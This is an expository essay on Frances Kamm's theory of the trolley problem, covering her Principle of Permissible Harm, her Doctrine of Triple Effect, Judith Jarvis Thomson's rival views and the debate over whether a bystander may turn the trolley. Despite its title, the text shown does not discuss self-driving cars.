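# Frances Kamm's theory of the trolley problem and its use for self-driving cars

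## What is the trolley problem, and does it matter whether a threat is redirected or newly created?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about killing one person to save several. In some imagined emergencies, most people judge the killing permissible, meaning only that it would not be wrong. In others, where just as many people live and die, most people judge it wrong, and the difference has proved hard to explain. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the central example in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976. Frances Kamm has worked on it for decades and has developed one of the most detailed solutions.

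Kamm set out that solution in her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007). She returned to it in March 2013, when she gave two Tanner Lectures on Human Values in Berkeley, the first titled *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013). The lectures became the book *The Trolley Problem Mysteries* (2015), which includes comments by Thomson, Thomas Hurka and Shelly Kagan, and Kamm's replies.

### Four cases and a side constraint

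Act consequentialists hold that it is always right to do whatever brings about the best outcome. If five survivors are a better outcome than one, this view implies that in the Transplant Case it is right for a doctor to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Nearly everyone thinks the doctor may not do this. Nonconsequentialists, including Kamm, agree, because they hold that an act can be wrong even when it produces the best outcome.

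But many nonconsequentialists sometimes accept killing one person to save five. In the Driver Case, the driver of a trolley that cannot brake can turn it away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one. She contrasted the driver with a judge who could stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man, which would appal most of us. Later writers mostly replaced the judge with the transplant doctor.

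*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) presents the other two standard cases. In the Bystander Case, the driver has fainted, and a passerby who finds a switch beside the track must decide whether to throw it. In the Topple Case, the only way to stop the trolley is to make a man fall from a bridge into its path, which kills him. The usual verdict is that the bystander may throw the switch but nobody may topple the man. In Kamm's version of the Topple Case, pressing a button makes the man fall, because she rejects the suggestion that only a hands-on push is wrong.

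On the nonconsequentialist view, a side constraint stops the doctor. A side constraint is a limit on how we may treat people, and we may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect it. It is more than a strong reason to be weighed against the good, since saving enough lives would always outweigh such a reason. Some philosophers identify these constraints with individual rights, and think those rights express what persons are.

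The simplest constraint, "do not kill an innocent person who threatens nobody", would also forbid the driver to turn the trolley. So the constraint must be more complicated, and Kamm defines the trolley problem as the task of finding it. Lillehammer points out in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays, that this definition is wider than either of Thomson's, which compared a surgeon first with the driver and later with the bystander. Kamm's definition also covers cases without trolleys, such as whether someone may divert a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city toward a country town.

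### Two early answers

The older of the two answers is the Doctrine of Double Effect, which holds that it is wrong to intend harm, even as a means to a good, but that the good can outweigh harm the agent only foresees. The doctor kills the healthy person to get his body, whereas the driver needs nothing from the man on the side track. Foot illustrates the difference by imagining that the man finds a foothold in the side of the tunnel and survives. The driver would not then get off and kill him. But if the judge could not hang his victim, he would have to kill him another way, because his plan requires a death.

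Foot nevertheless rejected the doctrine as an explanation because of the Gas Case. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom nobody can move. Making the gas seems wrong, even though, as in the Driver Case, it would save five people and kill one only as a side effect.

Defenders of the doctrine can partly answer this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine does not permit a harm merely because the agent did not intend it. The good must also be in proportion to the harm, and the agent must look for less harmful alternatives. The doctrine is therefore compatible with a ban on the gas, but it still does not explain why the driver may turn the trolley and the hospital may not use the gas, since the proportion is the same in both cases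 and neither has a less harmful option. Kamm also suggests that the doctrine may forbid too much. A driver might turn the trolley away from the five only because he wants his enemy on the other track dead. His motive is vile, but turning the trolley still seems permissible. If so, a bad intention can spoil the moral worth of an act without making the act impermissible.

Foot answered that we have a strict negative duty not to injure people and a weaker positive duty to help them. The driver will break a negative duty whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The doctor has to choose between injuring one person and failing to help five, and the duty not to injure comes first. The theory also explains the Gas Case, because the hospital would be injuring someone in order to help others. It is attractive because it gives the right verdict in all three cases with one familiar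 distinction.

Thomson used the Bystander Case to object to Foot's theory. The bystander must either let five people die or throw a switch and kill one. His choice has the same form as the doctor's, so on Foot's theory he must not throw the switch. Thomson felt that he may. She granted that a driver has responsibilities that a passer-by lacks, and that some people feel more discomfort about the bystander, but she did not think this discomfort showed the act to be wrong. Her objection succeeds only if the bystander may throw the switch, a view that Thomson withdrew in 2008 and Kamm still defends.

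Kamm's second objection does not depend on the bystander. If the driver could save the five only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path, he would be choosing between killing five and killing one, so on Foot's theory he should press it. To Kamm this seems as wrong as killing the healthy person for organs. She therefore thinks Foot's proposal permits some killings that are wrong, as well as forbidding some that are permissible.

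### Why the cases are artificial

Each of these theories ran into trouble over an invented story. Kamm defends the use of such stories by comparing them to scientific experiments. Two moral theories may agree about nearly everything that happens in ordinary life, so choosing between them requires a situation in which one implies that an act is permissible and the other implies that it is not. Such situations usually have to be made up. Some critics recommend spending less time on hard choices of this kind and more on making sure that in real life there is always another way out. Kamm replies that this would not help us test theories. If the trolley in the Driver Case had a working emergency brake, both theories would imply that the driver should use it.

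In this procedure, a philosopher starts with a few cases, proposes a principle that fits the judgements about them, looks for a new case that the principle gets wrong, revises the principle, and repeats the process. Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, a critical discussion of *Intricate Ethics*, quotes Kamm's instructions from the book. Kamm says that one should not dismiss a judgement merely because it conflicts with a simple and plausible principle, but should assume that some other principle can account for all the judgements and be ready for that principle to be surprising. Norcross calls this approach "preservationist", borrowing the philosopher Peter Unger's word for theorists who try to keep our judgements about cases intact. Kamm also prefers one person's careful judgements to a survey of everyone's.

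In the interview *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality* (Voorhoeve 2009), Kamm says that she has no considered judgement about a case until she has pictured it in detail, down to which way the side track runs. In her view, someone who hears "one against five" and answers at once has not yet pictured the case. She also values small variations on a case because they guard against overgeneralising from a principle that fits the first example and sounds right.

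Kamm also asks whether a principle that fits our judgements about cases expresses anything that matters morally, and she does not think agreement about those judgements settles this. When a psychologist told her that people in different cultures make the same distinctions about trolleys, she was uneasy, because people also share mistakes, for instance about probability. She allows that we might one day discover what underlies our judgements and decide that they are not worth keeping, though she says she gives up a judgement less readily than many of her colleagues.

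Kamm's method raises two fair worries. First, the cases fix every outcome in advance, whereas Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. Fixing the outcomes is good experimental practice, but a principle found this way doesn't cover how to handle risk. Second, the method relies on the philosopher's own judgement. If a reader imagines one of Kamm's cases as vividly as she does and reaches a different verdict, neither of them has an independent way to check their judgement.

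### Thomson's answer: a threat that already exists

If both Foot's theory and the Doctrine of Double Effect fail, we need another way to distinguish the bystander from the doctor. Thomson proposed examining the means by which the agent kills and saves, instead of treating the killing as a single unit. She was willing to grant that the bystander infringes the one man's right to life just as the doctor would infringe the healthy person's. She also accepted that rights trump utilities, so saving five lives is not enough to justify infringing such a right, and the bystander's act needs some other justification.

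Thomson argued that the bystander may turn the trolley because it is already threatening people and will kill somebody whatever he does. He redirects an existing danger from five people to one rather than creating a new danger. Thomson called this a "distributive exemption", a permission to arrange for something that will do harm anyway to harm fewer people.

Thomson added that the agent must not shift the threat by means that seriously infringe the one person's rights. The Topple Case shows why she needed this condition, since the man on the bridge also ends up facing a trolley that was heading for the five. Toppling him off the bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. But turning a trolley onto a side track is not itself an infringement, because the bystander would have done the man standing there no wrong if the trolley somehow missed him. Thomson treated the condition as a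 matter of degree. Most people she asked thought the bystander could borrow the one man's nail file without permission if he needed it to work the switch, and she was prepared to agree.

Thomson's best evidence is a pair of nearly identical hospital cases. In the first, a ceiling is about to fall on five recovering patients. We can hold it up by pumping a support mechanism, but the pumping will send lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson judged that we may not do this. In the second, lethal fumes from the heating system next door are already drifting toward a room of five patients, and we can deflect them toward a room with one. She thought that we may do this. In both cases, acting saves five patients and kills one with fumes, but only in the second are the fumes already a threat before we act.

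Two of Kamm's cases fit the same pattern. In the Bomb Case, the driver can stop the trolley by setting off a bomb, but a piece of the bomb will kill a bystander. In the Two-Trolleys Case, a second trolley is running along a track where it would hurt nobody. We can turn it so that it knocks the first trolley away from the five, but it will run over someone else on the way. Kamm thinks both acts are wrong, although nobody intends the deaths and the deaths do nothing to save the five. Thomson's proposal accounts for both verdicts, since the thing that kills the one is not the thing that threatened the five. The Two-Trolleys Case also shows that the bystander's act in the Bystander Case can't be permissible just because turning a trolley is a mild act, since the agent does nothing more violent in either case.

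Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why moving an existing burden, and nothing else, should be exempt. She defended the exemption on the grounds that it allows the acts that seem permissible and excludes the ones that seem wrong.

### New threats that Kamm permits

Kamm disputes that the proposal fits the cases. She calls it too narrow because redirecting a threat may be only one of several kinds of permissible act, and some of the others create new threats.

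Kamm's main example replaces the switch with a lazy Susan, a large turntable on which the five are sitting. Nobody can redirect the trolley, but a bystander can swing the five out of its way. In the first Lazy Susan Case, the turning table pushes another person into the trolley. In the second, the five arrive safely, but their presence in the new spot sets off a rockfall that kills someone. Kamm still judges this rescue permissible, even though it creates a new threat from rocks that were endangering nobody.

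In the breathing case, five patients are dying of organ failure and can cure themselves by means that hurt no one. Once cured, they will breathe normally, and the movement of their chests will stir up deadly germs that would otherwise have stayed where they were. The germs will reach one other person and kill him. Kamm thinks the five may still cure themselves, and she is explicit that they would be doing nothing wrong, not merely something we should forgive because they are desperate.

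One might object that this case proves little about bystanders, because people have special latitude when their own lives are in danger. Kamm replies that this latitude is limited, since the same five may not kill someone for organs or cure themselves with a gas that will poison a neighbour. She also gives a version of the Gas Case in which someone else does the rescuing. The gas is harmless to everyone, but spraying it shifts the air currents and carries the germs to one person. It seems to Kamm that we may use the gas, even knowing this will happen.

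The verdicts look like this side by side:

| Case | What threatens the five | What kills the one | Kamm's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, Bystander | trolley | the same trolley | permissible |
| Topple | trolley | the same trolley | wrong |
| Gas | illness | fumes | wrong |
| Bomb | trolley | piece of the bomb | wrong |
| Two-Trolleys | trolley | second trolley | wrong |
| Second Lazy Susan | trolley | falling rocks | permissible |
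| Breathing | organ failure | germs | permissible |

Thomson can deal with the Topple Case through her condition about rights. The last two rows are harder for her, because she wrote that we may do what will kill one to save five only by making the very thing that threatens the five threaten the one. Anyone who shares Kamm's verdict on the rockfall has to reject that claim.

Someone who does share it could still defend part of Thomson's view by supposing two separate permissions, one for redirecting threats and another for moving people to safety. Kamm has no conclusive argument against this. She argues only that if the turntable is permissible for essentially the same reason as the switch, that reason cannot be that an existing threat is redirected. Her method leads her to favor a single explanation, but this preference would be much less attractive if nobody could say what that explanation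 was.

Comparing the turntable case with Thomson's falling ceiling case gives at least a clue. In both, five people face one danger and one person dies from a new one, so the newness of the threat cannot be what makes the pumping wrong in the ceiling case. But the pumping releases fumes as a step toward making the five safe, whereas the rocks in the turntable case fall because the five are already safe. Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm starts from that difference.

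## How does Kamm separate permissible from impermissible harm?

Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH) turns the contrast between the ceiling and the turntable into a general rule about serious harm to innocent people who threaten nobody. In her second Tanner Lecture, *How Was the Trolley Turned?*, Kamm gives what she calls a rough description of one version. It has three clauses:

- It is permissible to act if the lesser harm results from the greater good, from a component of that good, or from a means whose noncausal flip side is that good or a component of it. The harm may even result directly.
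- It is impermissible to act if a mere means to the greater good directly causes the lesser harm.
- It is also impermissible to use a mere means to bring about a harm that is itself a mere means to the greater good.

### The parts of the principle

The greater good in these cases is that five people go on living, although one person dies. A component is some part of that good. When the trolley rolls away, the five have not yet lived the years that make saving them worthwhile. After comments from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Kamm accepted that, strictly, they have only a first instant of being out of danger at that moment. That instant is part of the longer life we expect them to have, and it helps to cause the rest. She thinks nobody should turn the trolley if the five would live for only that instant.

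The noncausal flip side is the hardest idea. If the trolley is the only danger, its moving away is the five's being free of it, rather than a cause of their being free, much as a guest's leaving a room does not cause the guest's absence. The five's safety is the flip side of the turning trolley, which also kills the one. It is easy to attach this relation to the throwing of the switch instead, but Kamm (2016) points out in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression* that throwing the switch only causes the trolley to turn.

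A mere means, by contrast, causes the rescue but is not part of it. The bomb could go off without moving the trolley, so the explosion cannot be the same thing as the five people being safe.

With these terms in place, the principle sorts the cases as follows:

| Case | What harms the one | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, Bystander | the turned trolley | its moving away is the five's being free of it | permissible |
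| Second Lazy Susan | falling rocks | the five's being safe makes them fall | permissible |
| Breathing | germs | the five's being well stirs them up | permissible |
| Gas | fumes | a mere means harms directly | wrong |
| Bomb | piece of the bomb | a mere means harms directly | wrong |
| Two-Trolleys | second trolley | a mere means harms directly | wrong |
| Harmless gas that moves germs | germs | a mere means harms only through something already there | not ruled out |
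| Topple | being hit after the fall | a mere means causes a harm that is itself a mere means | wrong |
| Transplant | removal of organs | a mere means causes a harm that is itself a mere means | wrong |

Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, thinks philosophers are wrong to concentrate on the man on the bridge and neglect the bomb. The bridge case alone may suggest that the wrong lies in using the victim. But the person killed by the bomb isn't used, so a complete account needs another explanation of why using the bomb is wrong.

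### What "directly" means

For Kamm, harm can be direct however many steps lead to it. If we build an elaborate contraption to stop the trolley and its last lever crushes a bystander, the contraption has killed him directly. Harm is indirect when we bring in something harmless in itself, but it disturbs something that was already there, which then kills someone. In her 2016 article, Kamm adds that using a dangerous thing we find on the scene also counts as direct, so it makes no difference that the second trolley in the Two-Trolleys Case was already running.

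*Intricate Ethics* contains several pairs of cases that depend on this distinction. In one, we are driving five dying people to hospital. Kamm thinks we may drive on if the vibrations will topple rocks beside the road onto a bystander, but not if the road is made of loose rocks that our wheels will send down on him. In another, a pilot in a just war may bomb a munitions factory although the vibrations will bring down the roof of a school and kill children, but not if pieces of the bomb will fly into the school. Brand-Ballard, in a review of the book, objects that Kamm expects readers to accept such judgements as fixed data, when many would see them as controversial conclusions in need of defence. The objection is fair for the hospital case. In both versions the same drive brings rocks down on the same person, and a reader who finds the two equally bad has little reason to care whether the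 harm is caused "directly".

### Substitution and subordination

The principle would be better justified if its causal distinctions reflected something that matters in itself. Kamm suggests that they reflect relations between the people who die and the people who live. In the permissible cases, one person is harmed in place of others, which she calls substitution. In the impermissible cases, we subordinate one person to others, either by using him for their benefit or by treating harm to him as less important than a device useful to them. Kamm offers this as a possible hypothesis, and says that to fully justify any such principle, we would have to find its deeper meaning.

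Subordination is easy to see when someone makes a man fall from a bridge to stop a trolley. The bomb case is harder to explain because its victim isn't used to save the five. Kamm argues that we would ordinarily choose not killing a person over setting off a bomb. If we set off the bomb because it will save the five, we let them transmit their value to it, so that using the bomb comes to outweigh a person's life. She thinks this is wrong, even though the five themselves may matter enough to justify turning the trolley.

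This explains the ban on the bomb, but it is less clear why it does not also ban the harmless gas that moves germs. Spraying that gas would not be worth a life either if it did not help the five. Kamm could reply that the gas is not what kills, so we never rank it above the person who dies. But that reply assumes that how the harm comes about matters, which is what needed explaining.

Kamm may also apply the notion of subordination too broadly. In the Trolley Tool Case, a trolley is about to destroy a tool that is needed to save many lives, and Kamm thinks we may not protect the tool by turning the trolley toward a person. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected that counting this as subordination stretches the notion, and Kamm expressed some sympathy with the complaint. Brand-Ballard finds that *Intricate Ethics* as a whole makes little progress in justifying its principles, as opposed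 to formulating them.

### The Loop Case

Thomson's Loop Case is the Bystander Case with a side track that curves round and rejoins the main track behind the five. If the loop were empty, a diverted trolley would come round and kill the five from the other side. But one person is on the loop, and hitting him will stop the trolley.

Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, considers the Loop Case particularly significant because it calls the Doctrine of Double Effect into question. The five survive only because the trolley hits the one, as in the Topple Case. So it seems that anyone who turns the trolley to save them must intend the hit, which the doctrine forbids. Yet Thomson thought turning the trolley was permissible, because she could not believe that an extra stretch of track made so great a moral difference.

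Kamm thinks the PPH can also permit turning the trolley in the loop case. When the trolley turns, the five are free of every threat they faced before anyone acted. Kamm calls this state the "structural equivalent" of the greater good, because it would be the greater good if nothing undermined it. But turning the trolley also creates a new threat, because the trolley will come round the loop towards the five unless something stops it. Hitting the one person removes this threat. The means that causes the harm, turning the trolley, thus already has a component of the greater good as its flip side, and the harm keeps that component from being undermined. Kamm calls her principle "downstreamish" because the harm is downstream of the five's first escape but upstream of their lasting survival.

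### Acting because of a harm

On intention, Kamm distinguishes effects we act in order to produce, effects we merely foresee, and effects we act because of, meaning that we would not act unless we expected them. Her Doctrine of Triple Effect (DTE) covers all three. As Brand-Ballard quotes it from *Intricate Ethics*, the doctrine holds that a greater good that we cause and expect "may justify a lesser evil* that we must not intend", even if we would not act unless we expected the evil. The asterisk widens "evil" to include involving someone in a way that leads to evil.

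Kamm's book illustrates this with an everyday example, the Party Case. A host wants to give a party so that everyone can have fun, but is unwilling to clean up alone. The host foresees that guests who have fun will feel indebted and help. The host gives the party because the guests will feel indebted, and would cancel it otherwise, but does not give it in order to make them feel indebted. Someone with that aim would have reason to do more to achieve it, such as mentioning what the wine cost.

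The bystander in the Loop Case turns the trolley to get it away from the five, just as the host gives the party for fun. The trolley's return corresponds to the mess, and the bystander goes ahead only because he expects that hitting the one person will prevent it. Kamm concludes that a rational agent need not intend every means to his end. If the means will arise as a side effect of something he has other reason to do, he can take advantage of it.

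The DTE still limits what else the bystander may do. Suppose that the trolley would jump over the person on the loop unless the bystander gave it an extra push. He does not need the push to get the trolley away from the five, so he would be giving it only in order to make the trolley hit the one. For Kamm, the push is also a mere means to the harm, like the button that topples the man, so the PPH forbids it too.

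Kamm applies the same reasoning to war. In her Munitions Grief Case, bombing a munitions plant will kill some children as a side effect. The raid is worthwhile only because the children's parents will be too stricken by grief to rebuild the plant quickly. Kamm holds that the pilots do not intend the deaths, even though the mission would be pointless if the children survived. She thinks it would be wrong to do anything more than bombing the plant requires to make sure the children die. Readers who are comfortable with the Party Case may hesitate here, since the raid depends on the children's deaths as completely as a terror attack would.

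### Producing a good and sustaining one

In the Tractor Case, the five face two dangers, a trolley and a deadly tractor. If we turn the trolley, it will hit one person, and his being hit will stop the tractor. Kamm thinks turning the trolley may well be wrong here, even though it is permissible in the Loop Case. In the Loop Case, hitting the one person stops a threat that we created by turning the trolley, so the harm sustains an escape we have already brought about. The tractor, however, was coming anyway, so the five are still about to die after the trolley is turned, and we need the harm to make them safe.

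A harm is not justified merely because it sustains a good. Richardson had read Kamm as permitting any harm necessary to sustain the greater good, and Kamm replied that Richardson had separated two distinctions that must be applied together. The first is whether the harm produces the good or sustains it. The second is what causes the harm, which must result from the good as it unfolds. In the extra push case, the hit would also sustain the five's escape, but it would result from the push rather than from the escape.

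### Otsuka's objection

The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks the bystander in the Loop Case does intend the hit. At a conference in 2007 he argued for this from a variant of the case, but he later dropped that argument because his own judgements about a parallel example did not support it. He also conceded to Kamm that the Rescue Test still counts against his view. In this test, the bystander has turned the trolley and then gets a chance to help the person on the loop escape. If he had intended the hit as his means, he would have reason to leave the person there. Kamm thinks he may help, which suggests that he never intended the hit.

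Otsuka combines an example of Kamm's with one of Parfit's to make a more troublesome case. Turning the trolley would send it round a circle to where it started, still heading for the five, but on the way it topples a man from a bridge into its path, and his body stops it. The turned trolley causes the hit, as in the Loop Case, so Kamm's reasons for permitting the Loop Case seem to apply. Yet the man suffers the same harm as in the Topple Case, and it would be strange if toppling him became permissible because we used the trolley to do it.

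Kamm's answer to a similar example of Norcross's suggests how she could condemn Otsuka's case and still permit the Loop Case. Norcross imagined speeding up a trolley so that it hits someone, and Kamm objected that the extra speed helps save the five only by causing the hit. She then revised the example so that the trolley needs the speed to jump over the five, and would loop back and kill them from behind if it did not hit someone else first. Speeding up then has what she calls an independent point, even though the trolley's return would defeat it if nobody were in the way. By this test, sending a trolley in a circle to where it began, as in Otsuka's case, seems to have no point apart from the man's fall.

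The Loop Case and Otsuka's case differ very little. In both, the trolley leaves the five for a while and would return to kill them if it did not hit someone. It would return from behind in the Loop Case and from the front in Otsuka's. Kamm's account of intention may still hold, because a bystander can have one aim and not the other. But it is hard to believe that the direction of the trolley's return decides whether we may kill a man, so anyone who thinks the killing is wrong in Otsuka's case has some reason to doubt the usual verdict on the Loop Case.

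### A case the principle gets wrong

Kamm gives her own counterexample to the PPH, Tractor Case II. It is like the Tractor Case, except that the trolley presses a switch as it turns away from the five, and the switch stops the tractor. The trolley still kills the one, but his death helps no one. Turning the trolley seems permissible. Yet the tractor still threatens the five until the trolley presses the switch, so neither the greater good nor any component of it is the flip side of the trolley's moving away, which only helps to cause that good. The PPH as stated therefore fails to permit an act that seems no worse than the bystander's.

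Kamm, crediting Hurka, says the principle ties removing a threat too closely to achieving the greater good. People often face several dangers, and we may remove one of them while harmless means deal with the rest. Under the looser rule she suggests, harm that is a side effect, or that sustains what we have already achieved, need only result from removing something that would have prevented the greater good. If we need the harm to produce a further good, such as stopping the tractor, it must result from a means that has a component of the greater good as its flip side.

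This repair gives the verdicts Kamm wants, but it requires a settled view of what counts as a component, and her view has varied. In 2008 she discussed five people who faced two threats, one of them an organ disease that only another person's death would cure. She said that being saved from one threat was already a component of the greater good. In the lecture, however, when five people have escaped the trolley but not the tractor, their escape does not seem to count as a component. On the 2008 view, Tractor Case II would satisfy the PPH after all. The first half of the original Tractor Case would also satisfy it, so the whole objection to that case would have to be that the harm produces a good instead of sustaining one.

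### Later versions

Kamm has never settled on a final form of the PPH. In *Intricate Ethics*, she combined it with the DTE into a Doctrine of Productive Purity. Under this doctrine, as Brand-Ballard describes it, a greater good cannot justify an evil that is necessary to produce it, but can justify an evil that its own components cause, even if that evil then helps to sustain the good. In the later lecture, Kamm returned to a version of the PPH and noted that a proper formulation should depend on whether the rescue *requires* the harm, not merely on whether the harm happens to bring the rescue about.

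Kamm later noticed that her breathing case was a poor test of whether the greater good itself may cause harm, because germs already in the room do the killing. In a better test, Cramped Quarters, six people are packed so tightly that when five of them recover and breathe normally, their chests press on the sixth and suffocate him. She does not settle whether saving the five would be permissible. If it would not, then perhaps even a greater good may permissibly lead to a lesser harm only through something already in the environment. But she suspects that a harmless gas, which is a mere means, may also permissibly lead to harm in that way. If so, the contrast between the good and a mere means, on which the PPH rests, might not help separate permissible from impermissible harm.

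Kamm calls a principle revised along these lines the Independent Intermediary Principle. It would still permit the bystander to turn the trolley, because the trolley was there before he acted. She also came to think that the part of the PPH about how harms come about might hold even when the person acting does not produce a greater good, as when someone protects only himself.

In *Rights and Their Limits*, Kamm (2022) proposes an account of permissible harm that also allows the victim to resist. The lecture had already noted that an act can be permissible even if its victim may permissibly resist it. Kamm accepts that the person on the side track may send the trolley back where it came from, even if it will then kill the five.

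## Does it matter who turns the trolley?

The Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH) concerns how a death comes about, so it gives the same answer for the driver and the bystander. Thomson came to reject this view, arguing in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) that the driver must turn the trolley and the bystander must leave the switch alone. If she was right, Foot's distinction between killing and letting die is enough to explain both cases, and Kamm has been trying to explain a permission that bystanders do not have.

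*Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) traces Thomson's change of mind to her graduate student Alex Friedman. Friedman examined the proposed solutions to the trolley problem, including Thomson's own, and found that none worked. He concluded that there was nothing to solve, because the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley. Thomson agreed and gave two arguments for that conclusion.

### Thomson's case against the bystander

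In Thomson's Three-Option Case, the bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley right, where it will kill a workman, or left, where it will kill the bystander himself. If he does nothing, the five will die. Thomson held that he may not send it right. Her principle, which Kamm calls the Self-Cost Claim, is that someone who wants to do a good deed and can bear the loss it requires may do it only by bearing that loss himself, other things being equal.

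A sympathetic blog post, Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Trolley Non-Problem* (2012), quotes Thomson's comparison with a thief. Someone wants to send money to Oxfam and could give his own, but he doesn't feel like it, so he steals another person's money and sends that. Thomson thought the bystander who kills the workman acts much worse than this thief, because the bystander makes someone else give up his life.

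The bystander does not have to kill himself either. Dying for five strangers would go beyond duty, and Thomson even took a readiness to do so as a sign of a serious moral defect. He also may not toss a coin to decide whether he or the workman dies. Shaver (2011) reports in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that Thomson thought it would be unfair to expose the workman to an even chance of death for the sake of an optional good deed. A bystander who is unwilling to die must therefore let the five die.

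Thomson then removed the left-hand track, which leaves the original Bystander Case. She argued that a bystander who would not have given his own life cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to take the workman's. She thought this applied to nearly all of us.

Thomson's second argument covers the rare bystander who would have given his own life to save the five. The workman may not be as generous and has no duty to be. A bystander who turns the trolley makes the workman die for the five without the workman's consent. The bystander also has an innocent alternative, because on her view letting the five die does them no injustice.

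The driver does not have the option of merely letting the five die. Thomson imagined a car driver whose brakes fail as he approaches five people in the street. He can steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he will run the five down, and he could not plausibly say that he had only let them die. She thought the same was true of a trolley driver. Her principle for drivers is that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. She thought the driver should kill himself if he could save the five that way. But, as Shaver points out, she also held that a driver who cannot save them that way must turn the trolley toward the one, even if he would have been unwilling to die.

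The great advantage of Thomson's view is its simplicity. It separates the driver from the transplant doctor with a distinction that many people already accept, without relying on noncausal flip sides. Its main drawback is that most people would have to give up their verdict on the bystander to accept it. Thomson also admitted that she had no convincing account of why negative duties outweigh positive ones. According to Mahon, she ranked the need for such an account "among the most pressing in all of moral theory".

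### Imposing a cost and demanding a sacrifice

Kamm first questions the step from three options to two. If we could stop a murderer by shooting him in the leg, it would be wrong to kill him, but killing him may be permissible when it is the only way to stop him. Thomson could answer that we would shoot the murderer in the leg if we could, whereas the bystander may decline to kill himself, so removing the option of killing himself should change nothing. Kamm replies that an option can matter even if nobody takes it. Someone who could sacrifice either himself or another person may have to treat the two alike, and that requirement no longer applies when he cannot sacrifice himself.

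Kamm does not rely on this reply, however, because she thinks the bystander may turn the trolley toward the workman even in the Three-Option Case. Her main objection is that Thomson conflates imposing a loss on someone with demanding that he sacrifice himself. A bystander who refuses to die for the five is in no position to demand that the workman volunteer, or to blame him for refusing. But turning the trolley does not involve asking the workman to volunteer.

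Kamm gives several examples in which people may impose losses on others that they would not, and need not, accept themselves. A country may draft soldiers even if neither the people who set up the draft nor the people it conscripts had a duty to volunteer. A witness may give evidence that convicts someone else, although he would not testify against himself. In her closest parallel to the trolley case, someone puts a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill another person. Kamm thinks he may do this even if he would not have put up the shield if the trolley were going to bounce toward him. These examples also count against Thomson's argument from consent, since the people who bear the losses did not agree to them and had no duty to agree.

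Kamm later reported that Thomson, responding to the lecture in Berkeley, answered the first example by saying that a government may perhaps draft people but one citizen may not draft another. That is a good answer, and Kamm had allowed that perhaps only governments may draft. The witness also acts within a public institution. The shield is therefore the most important example, because it involves a private person doing something that kills. Anyone who accepts Thomson's view of the switch could condemn the shield as well, but it is harder to believe that we wrong a man by protecting other people from a trolley.

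Shaver raises another objection to the Self-Cost Claim. A president who dodged the draft as a young man perhaps cannot decently regard himself as entitled to draft others, but whether he may introduce a draft depends on whether the country needs one, not on his past. Similarly, someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives has a poor character, but he should still blacken another person's toenail if that will save them. Shaver also notes that, by Thomson's reasoning, an unwilling bystander could look for someone who would have been willing to die and let that person decide. If the argument from consent fails, that person may turn the trolley. It would be strange if the workman's fate depended on whether a more generous passer-by was available.

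Thomson's best defence is to drop her appeal to what the bystander would be willing to do and say instead that we may impose on others only the harms we would have had a duty to accept ourselves. This principle allows the blackened toenail and forbids turning the trolley. Shaver replies that we are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than we are of any such principle. That is probably true of most readers, but it would not have persuaded Thomson, who had given up that judgement.

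### The limits on the driver

Kamm's next reply is stronger because it concerns the driver, on whom she and Thomson mostly agree. She raises the same objection to Thomson's principle for drivers that she raised to Foot's theory. If the driver must not kill five when he can kill one instead, he must topple the man from the bridge when that is his only way to spare the five (the Driver Topple Case). He must also set off the bomb in the Bomb Case, but Kamm thinks he may not do either.

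In Kamm's view, whether the driver may kill the one person depends on how he would do it. Someone might instead explain these limits by the driver's job. He is responsible for driving his trolley as well as possible, and perhaps this permits him to steer toward the one person but not to topple people or set off bombs. Kamm answers that if he could stop the trolley with a bomb that would hurt nobody, he would have to use it, even though explosives are not part of his job.

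Thomson could restrict her principle so that the driver must kill one instead of five only if he can do so by permissible means. But then she would need to say which means are permissible, which is the question Kamm's theory is meant to answer. So even if no bystander may turn a trolley, part of the trolley problem remains.

In the Bystanding Driver Case, the driver is thrown from the trolley and lands beside a switch. If he does nothing, he will be letting the five die, but he will also become their killer, because he started the trolley. Kamm thinks he may turn the trolley, killing one person. If she is right, it is sometimes permissible to kill one person when the alternative at that moment is letting five die.

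Kamm acknowledges that Foot's rule would survive if it were amended to say that one may not kill one person to avoid merely letting others die, but may kill to avoid becoming the killer of others. The amended rule permits the thrown driver to act but not the ordinary bystander. However, it also permits too much. Thomson imagined a surgeon who had caused his five patients' organ failures and would become a killer if they died. She concluded that he had no more right than any other surgeon to cut up a healthy person. Kamm thinks the thrown driver likewise may not topple anyone.

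### Saving eight people by letting five die

Kamm thinks the strongest argument for Thomson's conclusion is one Thomson did not give. In the Saving-by-Letting-Die Case, a trolley is about to kill eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block a path that only the bystander could have used to rescue five other people from a separate danger. Kamm thinks he should turn it right. That means he should let five people die rather than kill one, so it is hard to see why he may kill one rather than let five die in the Bystander Case.

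Kamm's first thought is that the trolley on the right threatens only a means of saving the five, and we may not kill a person to protect a means. She is applying her verdict about protecting a tool to a path. This explanation does not cover a second version of the case, in which turning the trolley right will disconnect a life-support machine that belongs to the bystander and is keeping five people alive. Kamm counts turning right as letting the five die, because the bystander would be ending aid that he was free to end. She thinks he should turn the trolley right in this version too.

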